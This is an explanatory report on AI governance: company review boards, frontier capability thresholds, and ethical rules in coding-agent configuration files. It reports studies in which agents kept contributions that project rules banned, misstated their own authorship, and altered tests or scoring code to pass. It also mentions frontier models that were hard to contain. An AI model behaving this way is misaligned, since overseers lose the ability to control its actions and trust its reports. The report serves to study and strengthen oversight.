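Microsoft reports that its Phi-4 speech model inferred personal characteristics, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. An instruction telling the model not to do this cut the figure to 0.4%. However, anyone can download Phi-4, and a developer who leaves out the instruction loses the protection.

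Microsoft tightened a filter on its image models to reduce the risk of harmful pictures of children. The tighter filter also blocked some harmless pictures, which the company accepted. Reviewers at a gate often face the same trade-off, since most safeguards make a product somewhat worse for ordinary users.

Microsoft's chapter on release decisions does not report how many of the 2,500 products were changed, delayed or refused because of review, so readers cannot tell whether Smart Impression is typical.

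### Google and IBM

Google has different reviewers for models and for the products built on them. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications go through central expert reviews and several other forums. Reviewers decide whether a product needs more safeguards. Google often introduces a product in stages to check different languages and regions. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet directors considers the long-term risks of AI, but it gives advice and does not approve launches.

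IBM relies more on people inside each business unit. IBM (2024) says that employees called AI Ethics Focal Points first review each proposed use of AI. They consider what data the system uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for harm. They can settle low-risk cases themselves. Higher-risk cases require a formal risk assessment and a review by IBM's ethics board, which a committee of the company's most senior leaders oversees.

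IBM's reviewers also compare each case with ones they have reviewed before. This could make their verdicts more consistent, but it could also lead them to keep repeating an early mistake.

IBM's board began in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board and is now the Responsible Technology Board. According to IBM, the board's co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison is fair as long as governance sometimes slows or stops a release.

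| | Microsoft | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | All generative AI releases, with a second review for sensitive uses | Models and applications before launch | Proposed uses of AI, with higher-risk ones going to the board |
| Who reviews | Responsible AI experts, and a specialist team for sensitive uses | DeepMind's forum for models, other experts and forums for applications | Focal Points, then the board |
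| Number of cases | Nearly 2,500 generative AI and over 450 sensitive-use cases in a year | Not given | Not given |
| Number refused | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Refusals on record

The companies have disclosed individual refusals. In 2023 Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In its own report that year, *Governing AI*, Microsoft gave the example of refusing a Californian police department's request for real-time facial recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras.

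*Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, describes other cases, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at three companies. Google's cloud division spent weeks discussing a financial firm's plan to use AI in lending decisions, then turned the firm down because the system might repeat racial and gender biases. Google also blocked new features that analysed emotions. IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

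These cases show that reviewers at large companies have refused requests and that their refusals have held. Most of the cases, however, involved a single customer's request. A company loses much less by refusing one client than by cancelling a product it has already advertised, so the cases provide little evidence about what would happen if reviewers objected to a flagship model.

Even a complete count of refusals would be hard to interpret. If a board refuses nothing, it may be a formality, or teams may have dropped their worst ideas because they expected a refusal. A company could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many projects teams withdrew after submitting them, how many changed before approval, and how often an executive overruled the reviewers.

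### An audit inside the company

Reviewers at a gate usually depend on documents the product team has written. An internal audit lets them collect their own evidence. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, sets out a method in five stages. It borrows from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors check work before a failure can hurt anyone. For the CV feature, the audit might run like this:

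| Stage | What auditors do in general | What they might do for the CV feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose, the principles it should meet and the harm it could do | Ask why the company wants to rank applicants, and who could lose an interview |
| Mapping | Find out who built and who is affected by each part, and interview the people involved | Learn that nobody on the team chose the training data, which came from an earlier project |
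| Artifact collection | Gather the records that the team should have kept | Request the datasheet and model card, and note that the card omits older women |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate how likely and how serious each failure is | Run 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs and write a final report | Require a new model, or recommend that the company drop the feature |

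The third stage is useful even when the documents are poor, because auditors can use missing records to decide where to look. The final stage produces a file that links each decision to its evidence.

Unlike outsiders, internal auditors can examine code and training data that the company would never publish, and they can do so before release. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an employer, and perhaps its interests and blind spots, with the team they are auditing. They also say that a proper audit is slow and methodical, which suits few AI companies.

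The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. It reports no trial in a company, so it shows how an audit could work but not that audits change products. An audit also needs a review gate where someone has the power to withhold approval. Without one, the company could release the CV feature even if the auditors recommended dropping it, and the audit would only record the problem.

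### Capability thresholds at the frontier laboratories

The companies that build the most capable models have added a different kind of gate, set out in published safety frameworks. Each company defines in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model reaches the threshold for one of these abilities, the company must put specified safeguards in place before release, such as filters that block certain answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

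Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has added one for the ability to manipulate people on a harmful scale. It tested Gemini 3 against these levels and published its reasons for considering the model safe to deploy. It also gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

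On paper, this is close to an actionable rule, because the company has fixed both the test and the consequence before anyone sees the results. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since testers may miss one that a determined user with more time would find. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Applying safeguards under that uncertainty is cautious, and it also saves the company a long argument about borderline results.

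More recent decisions still depend on judgement. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types, according to its September 2026 system card. In November it decided that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

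The clearest case of a company holding back a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Microsoft, because it judged the model much better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations would use it to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

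On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had therefore lasted about two months, which gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to prepare a safer product. This did affect a release, but Anthropic was restraining itself, so it is weaker evidence on whether its reviewers could stop a launch that its executives wanted.

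Three days later, an outside authority did stop a release. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No executive at Anthropic could overrule that decision. As of early November, the government was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, so outsiders had little way to judge whether it was using this power well.

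In AI laboratories, management usually makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. The framework's requirements offer the least protection when competition is strongest, because OpenAI may relax them, under conditions such as announcing the change, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

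A gate at release may also come too late for the most powerful models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

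Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would satisfy a release gate, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes control while writing the company's own code. To deal with this risk, a company would need another gate before its own staff use the model, and perhaps one before training continues. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

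None of these thresholds concerns unfair hiring, so the CV company would still need a gate of its own.

### What researchers have found about boards

Emily Hadley, Alan Blatecky and Megan Comfort (2024) gave the first detailed account of algorithm review boards in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They interviewed 17 people in technical roles at companies, public bodies, universities and non-profits. Financial firms had strong procedures for checking models, and health organisations often had boards that reviewed algorithms.

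The interviews suggested that such boards were among the more influential ways to govern AI inside an organisation. They seemed to work best when they had leaders' support and were part of checks the organisation already had to carry out. Money was the greatest obstacle. Hadley and colleagues also concluded that the ethics committees which approve research on human participants were not enough on their own. At the CV company, for example, such a committee might protect the people who test the recruiter's screen but never consider the applicants.

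These findings are plausible, but they come from 17 people's impressions. The researchers did not compare products from organisations with and without a board, and they called for research on how to measure a board's effectiveness.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has better figures and stronger enforcement. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and can ask for changes. The university does not release the money until the process is complete.

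*Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, evaluated the review process in its first year, when it covered an AI grant programme. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the choice of people to involve in the research, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who took part in the evaluation were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%.

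This is evidence of change at an early stage, when a redesign takes little work, and everyone took part because their funding depended on it. But the researchers reported the influence themselves, and people may describe a review favorably if they will have to go through it again. The review also covers research, not products. A company that delays a launch may lose customers to a competitor, which is more serious than a professor waiting two weeks for a grant. Stanford's panel improved proposals mostly through discussion, and a product team under competitive pressure might be less open to that.

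### Software takes over at Meta

Meta is a rare documented case of a company weakening an existing review gate. For years, human reviewers assessed almost all new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and the spread of harmful content, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval. Internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025 showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*).

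Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually gives an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for their help. EMARKETER also cited an earlier report in The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

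Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit those that no person had reviewed, but the internal documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

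In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, said technology could now handle routine work, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

In March 2026, Meta published its own account of the result, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026). It describes a system in which AI usually does the first pass, experts check its accuracy and concentrate on difficult cases, and manual processes are "the fallback". Protti says this has produced dramatically better outcomes, but gives no error rates and does not say how many launches the software or the experts delayed.

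There are good reasons to automate part of the review work. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it had 20,000 and each took one expert three days, it would need about 270 full-time reviewers. According to Protti, the software also examines proposals and flags problems while engineers are still writing the code, when problems are easy to fix. A human board that meets a week before launch cannot catch them that early.

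Critics doubt that software can make the judgements involved. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, argues that reviewers have to understand who will use a product, in what setting and whom it will affect. For example, a system that reads the CV feature's code could spot a missing privacy notice, but it would have more trouble predicting that recruiters will stop reading after the first page.

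Meta's human reviewers also made mistakes, however. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A fair assessment of the software would therefore compare its mistakes with those of the reviewers it replaces, but Meta has not published data on either.

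Its promise to audit the automated decisions is worth little without knowing the size of the audit. Suppose the software decides 18,000 cases a year, 1% of them contain a serious risk, and it catches 95% of those. It would miss nine. If auditors check 500 of the 18,000 decisions at random, the chance that they find even one of the nine is

1 − (1 − 500/18,000)⁹ ≈ 22%.

An audit would most likely find nothing, and Meta could easily mistake that for proof that the system works. Auditors would do better to focus on products for children or other sensitive uses, and to submit test cases with known faults.

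A company could also give software only some of the reviewers' powers. At the CV company, the software might flag problems, request more evidence or stop a release, but only a person could approve a product that affects access to work. The company would still save time on paperwork, and a mistake by the software would be more likely to delay a release than to let a harmful product through.

### Timing, independence and delay

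Critics of review gates raise three main problems. One is that a review just before launch, like a late impact assessment, comes after most of the important decisions. The company could follow Canada's example and have two gates, one for deciding whether to rank applicants at all and another for examining the finished model.

Delay harms the public as well as the company. If the CV feature treats women more fairly than the recruiters it assists, applicants face a less fair process for as long as the feature waits for review. Reviewers should therefore compare the product with what people use now, and the company should set a deadline for their decision. If they miss it, the case should go to a senior manager rather than pass automatically. Low-risk changes, such as a new font on the recruiter's screen, don't need board review.

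Independence is harder to arrange, because reviewers who report to the head of product will think about their next promotion before they block that person's launch. American bank regulators addressed a similar problem in their 2011 guidance on financial models, which called for "effective challenge" from people with the competence to find faults, the incentive to look for them and enough influence to have them corrected. A small company could hire an outside reviewer whom only the board can dismiss, and require a written reply to every objection.

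A review gate can withhold approval, which checklists, model cards and impact assessments cannot do on their own. If an engineer asks for two more weeks to test the results for older women, her manager has more reason to agree when the product cannot ship without that test. Teams that expect a hard review may also fix problems beforehand, so a gate can have an effect even if reviewers never withhold approval.

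The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, could advise the company but had no veto. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members publicly resigned, and Axon then paused the project.

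## Can ethical rules be written into the instructions of coding agents?

Review boards examine products after they are designed and written, and coding agents now write much of the code. These are AI systems that plan a programming task, edit files, run tests and open a pull request with little human help. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions that September. An engineer on the CV feature may never type the line that lowers an applicant's score for a career break. But the company can give the agent written rules, as it does the engineer.

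### Requests and limits

An agent configuration file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file in a project's repository with instructions for how a coding agent should behave in that project. The agent loads it at the start of every session. A skill is a similar set of instructions for one kind of task, such as reviewing a pull request, and the agent loads it only when that task comes up. Developers write both in ordinary language, and the model can fail to follow them, as it can with any other part of its prompt.

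Permission settings and hooks work differently, because the software around the model applies them. A permission setting can forbid an action or make the agent ask a person first. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as just before the agent saves its changes, and it can block the action. For the CV feature, the settings might include these lines:

```
"deny": ["Read(./applicants/**)"],
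"ask":  ["Bash(git push:*)"]
```

The first line stops the agent from opening the folder of real applicants' CVs, and the second makes it ask before sending code to the shared repository.

A written instruction can cover almost anything, but the agent may ignore it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a missed instruction can go unnoticed unless hooks or automated checks back it up. Settings are enforced, but they cover only what their author thought of. An agent that cannot open the applicants' folder might still run a program that prints the contents, and no setting can express "treat applicants fairly".

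### What developers ask of their agents

Treude and colleagues searched AGENTS.md files for ethical guidance. They inspected 25 repositories and published six examples, which show that the practice exists but not how common it is. In one repository, developers told the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", such as keeping a human in the loop and being transparent. This instruction is so vague that almost any behavior could be said to comply with it.

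Another repository's instructions included sample names such as John Smith, José García, Lakshmi Patel and Ahmed Hassan. The agent had to check whether people with the same qualifications but different names got different outcomes. This gives the agent a task and a way to recognise failure. The agent can also turn the check into an automated test, which will keep running after the session ends and will catch human engineers' mistakes too.

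Gao and colleagues then collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public repositories in August 2026 and used two language models to find statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. People checked samples of the results. At least one such statement appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction to the agent |
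|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before committing or deleting anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain the changes and admit what you did not test |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the text translatable and support screen readers |
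| Contestability | 1.2% | Report judgement calls so that a person can overrule them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep the user's own style when editing |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the work you create for volunteer reviewers |

Many of these rules are ordinary good engineering. Programmers were keeping passwords out of code, for example, long before anyone wrote AI ethics principles. Gao and colleagues matched the content of each statement to a principle but did not try to find out why the developer wrote it, so the 39.4% figure does not measure developers' ethical concern.

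The rules also protect a narrow group of people. In a closer reading of 679 files, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20% mentioned the software's users or society. None of the 93 files on fairness dealt with discrimination. Part of the reason may be that most public repositories contain tools for programmers, which don't make decisions about people. A company's private instructions for hiring software might differ, but nobody has published a study of those.

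Developers also rely heavily on asking agents to follow ethical rules. Hooks, permission settings and similar files, which can enforce rules, made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a hook can block a harmful command without containing any words that the models would classify as ethical.

Of 15 instruction files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, six included instructions to leave out or remove any sign of the agent's involvement, although many open-source projects require contributors to disclose the use of AI.

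### Do agents follow the rules?

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these instructions. Several other groups have tested whether agents follow instructions, mostly with rules unrelated to ethics.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions in real projects with the code that agents then wrote in those projects. They generated a small program to check each instruction and could test 2,053 instructions. Agents always followed 54% of these and never followed 37%. Few instructions were followed only some of the time, partly because the typical instruction applied to only three sets of changes. A manager who spot-checks a few rules and finds that agents obey them all therefore learns little about whether agents obey the others.

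The researchers could test only instructions whose effects are visible in the code. That usually rules out instructions such as "Run the tests before finishing" and "consider who could be harmed". Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions concerned security.

Wording makes a difference. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the configuration files of 86 programming tasks. The rule required the agent to put a marker comment in every function it added or changed. They wrote it in four ways and counted how often the agent obeyed in full:

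| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78% | 72% | 7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify…" | 64% | 36% | 1% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify… without…" | 71% | 17% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed the rule, and even in the best result the rule was broken in more than a fifth of sessions. The results come from a single harmless rule with one sentence for each wording, so the exact figures may not apply to other rules. But direct wording worked better than conditional wording wherever wording made a clear difference. This matters for ethical rules because people tend to write them as prohibitions or conditions, such as "never use an applicant's age" or "if the change affects applicants, ask first".

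Coding agents are least likely to follow rules that require them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real problems from open-source projects that had rules about AI contributions. When the rule was not in a file that loaded automatically, the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs.

Some rules required an extra step, such as running certain tests or disclosing that an AI had written the code. After one message naming the rule they had broken, the agents had run the required tests in 90% to 100% of cases and truthfully disclosed their role in 55% to 97%. In some of the disclosure failures, the agent signed its work with the name of another company's model.

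Other projects banned AI contributions altogether, but no agent refused the work unprompted. When the researchers quoted the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their contributions, the most compliant agent did so in 7 of 30 cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, kept its contribution in all 30. When a project's rules reserved a step for a human, no agent left that step to one, though this was tested in only 37 runs.

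The test was hard because the user had asked for a fix that the project's rule forbade, so the agent had to put the project ahead of the user. Newer models may behave better, though more capable models did not do better here. Even so, the result is a warning for the many projects that rely on an agent to stop for approval. In Gao's sample, the most common kind of accountability rule required the agent to request approval before acting. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge.

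Results from ContextCov, a system cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), also support this advice. ContextCov turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance reached 88% with these checks, compared with 67% when the agent received the same rules only in its prompt.

### Telling an agent to be fair

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested fairness instructions in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave language models 343 programming tasks that involve judging people, such as deciding who is suitable for a job in journalism. Each program could use relevant facts, such as a degree in journalism, and irrelevant ones, such as gender and religion. They then ran each program on imaginary people who were identical except for one irrelevant fact. For the worst model, about 61% of the working programs treated such people differently. For example, one program accepted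 any journalism graduate who was not transgender.

Telling the model to act as a fair programmer made the bias worse. Rabbi and colleagues also tried a team of agents with separate roles, such as requirements engineer, developer and tester. Adding a fairness instruction to every role gave worse results than adding none. They suggest that no agent carried out the duty when all of them shared it, much as human engineers pass responsibility along a supply chain.

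A separate fairness agent worked much better. Before any code is written, it sorts the available facts into those the task needs and those the program must not use, and it forbids anything the task description does not call for. Afterwards it checks the code and has violations rewritten. This reduced bias by 65% compared with a single developer agent. Rabbi and colleagues also report that it raised the programs' correctness from 76% to 84%, but they count ignoring irrelevant personal facts toward correctness, so the two gains partly overlap.

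Some of the evidence on instructions is positive. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that reasoning made biased programs much less common, although Rabbi and colleagues found, on a different set of tasks, that asking a model to reason step by step increased bias. A team should therefore test an instruction on its own code before relying on it.

The fairness agent would also miss some problems in the CV feature. It would forbid the use of gender, but it would probably allow "years of continuous employment" if the job description asked for experience, and that criterion would still count against carers. Checking the code also wouldn't reveal any bias the scoring model had learned from past hiring.

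### Who answers for code that an agent wrote?

Developers mostly want to keep the final say. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (*What Should I Do?*, 2026) asked 860 developers at Microsoft in 2025 where they did and did not want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. On average, 91% found a guideline relevant and 89% wanted to adopt it.

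Several guidelines would make good instructions for an agent:

- Ask for clarification instead of guessing.
- Deliver changes in pieces that a person can review.
- Hold consequential changes until a person signs them off.
- Never certify the quality of your own work.

One developer wanted human approval enforced by "actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". Choudhuri and colleagues propose turning the guidelines into skills but have not tested whether agents would follow them or whether the resulting software would be better. The ratings therefore belong on the second rung of the evidence ladder, and they come from volunteers, who may hold stronger views than most. The guidelines also concern developers' own work. None addresses whether a product treats the people it affects fairly, and the only one that mentions fairness is about assigning tasks to colleagues.

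Some of the developers thought that labelling AI-written code would help reviewers. Others feared it would let colleagues excuse mistakes by blaming the AI.

That fear points to the main argument against delegating responsibility to an agent. Whoever is responsible for a decision has to answer for it and bear some consequence if it was wrong. An agent has no job or savings to lose, and a rejected applicant cannot sue it. The people who chose the agent, wrote its instructions and released its work can all be held to account. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and draws practical advice for software teams from them. It notes that the phrase "the agent decided" names no accountable person, and recommends recording, for every change, which agent and configuration produced it and who approved it.

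Cheong and colleagues also warn that many ethical choices look like technical details. An agent that adds a feature may decide how long to keep personal data or whether a blind person can use the new screen. The engineer who approves the pull request may not notice these choices. The researchers suggest that a team list the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, and have the agent report every decision the task left open. Their advice rests on philosophical arguments, and nobody has tested it with software teams.

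A signature can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. If management expects an engineer to approve 30 pull requests a day, her name on a biased one is little evidence of who caused the problem, so the record should also include whoever set that pace.

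### When there is too much to review

The value of human approval depends on how much attention reviewers pay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company came close in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of its pull requests.

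The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by any person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many comments as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Teams could still formally comply with a rule that a person must approve every change, but after this shift the rule would be a much weaker check in practice.

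Code quality showed no sharp drop. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and the researchers found no sign of a surge in urgent fixes. But a stable reversal rate is poor evidence about fairness, because engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, and a model can rank women lower without breaking anything.

The study covered one company that had embraced AI, and the researchers could not assign the tools at random. They also found that reviewers there were no less likely to look at a pull request if an AI had written it. The evidence from open-source AI projects is also uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the human review rate was typically about eight points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

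Many teams respond by using AI to review code as well. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing volume of code is one reason. An AI reviewer can catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, but, like an AI grader, it may miss the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks. Some developers in Choudhuri's survey therefore review with a model from a different company.

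Teams can also have people review some changes more closely than others. A reviewer with two hours a day can give 12 minutes to each of 10 pull requests, but only six minutes to each of 20. If only two of the 20 affect how the software scores applicants, she could spend half an hour on each of those and about three minutes on each of the rest. The team would then have to rely mostly on automated tests to check the other 18, and it would need a reliable way to identify the two.

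### A bad rule and a good one

A bad rule for the CV team's AGENTS.md file might read:

> When appropriate, make sure the ranking is fair and follows ethical AI guidelines.

It starts with a condition, leaves fairness undefined and produces nothing that anyone could check. A better version consists of short, direct instructions (the details are invented):

```
Run scripts/paired_cv_test after every change to scoring/.
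Copy its full output into the pull request description.
Use only the inputs listed in scoring/approved_inputs.txt.
Leave tests/fairness/ and approved_inputs.txt unchanged.
```

The script runs a paired test on 500 pairs of CVs, varying names and career breaks, and fails if any gap exceeds the 2 points that the team's requirement on career breaks allows. Since the agent may ignore any of these lines, each one has a counterpart that does not depend on its cooperation:

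| Instruction | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|
| Run the test | GitHub runs it again and blocks the merge if it fails |
| Report the output | GitHub attaches its own result to the pull request |
| Use only approved inputs | A second test compares the model's inputs with the list |
| Leave the tests and the list alone | GitHub requires the data scientist's approval for any change to them |

The last row matters because an agent that can rewrite the fairness test can make any ranking pass it. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the research group METR that leading models had altered tests or scoring code to improve their results.

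With these checks in place, the written instructions mainly save time, because an agent that follows them will fix most failures before a person sees the pull request. The data scientist still has to decide which inputs belong on the list, and somebody has to defend the 2-point limit. The rule covers only the scoring code, so the recruiter's screen would need its own rules and tests.

The team can test the arrangement with little effort. In a copy of the project, an engineer could ask the agent to add applicants' ages to the model's inputs, then see whether the agent objects, whether the tests catch the change and whether the reviewer notices it.

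## Does the organisation matter more than the tool?

A fairness test that blocks a merge achieves little if the head of product overrides it whenever a launch is due. Many researchers who study technology companies have concluded that engineers lack time, authority and protection more than they lack methods. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. But a similar number report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, so we can't tell from these counts which problem matters more.

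### Volunteers and "ethics owners"

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Performance reviews mostly rewarded work that brought in revenue, and volunteers struggled to get credit for anything else. Companies usually acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators. Some employees therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

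A data scientist who volunteered with one company's responsible AI team had noticed ethical problems but could not act on them because "more senior people are making the decisions". Several other participants said colleagues listened to them only because they were senior themselves. The researchers used personal contacts to recruit people who already did this work, so the share of volunteers may be quite different elsewhere.

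Some companies assign a particular person to coordinate their work on ethics across divisions. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls these people "ethics owners". It draws on interviews with 17 people, most of them ethics owners, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. The participants often could not say where their job belonged, since legal, policy, research and product design staff all did similar work. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews.

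One of them said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". This argument is strongest when a scandal is likely. It is weaker for the CV feature, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and a biased ranking might never cost the company anything.

Metcalf and colleagues also warn that the industry's ethics work may end up conforming to the industry's own beliefs that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve social problems and that the market should determine what companies build. An ethics owner who shares these beliefs may propose a better fairness tool but never ask whether software should rank applicants at all.

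### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Most said that product teams were friendly and willing to help. But the ethics staff could seldom require those teams to do anything, so they depended on persuasion and personal contacts.

Product managers controlled the schedule and often the money for new data or a fairness evaluation. Teams often asked participants for advice only after training the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Participants had better experiences when teams consulted them while the product was still an idea. One participant very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach can work as long as the fairer product also sells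 better.

Targets and reorganisations also got in the way of ethics work. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find evidence that harm from the product would cost the company more than reducing its use would. He never saw evidence that strong. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Companies reorganised their teams often, which gave the intern three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation can cut ethics staff off from colleagues they have spent months winning over.

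A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that each product team had its own standards and procedures. He thought ethical problems rarely surfaced around a launch because the company was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

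People who raised concerns took a personal risk. One participant had started his company's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day, with nothing to protect him if he did. Many said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews may therefore leave out some of the people at greatest risk.

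### What happens when an engineer objects

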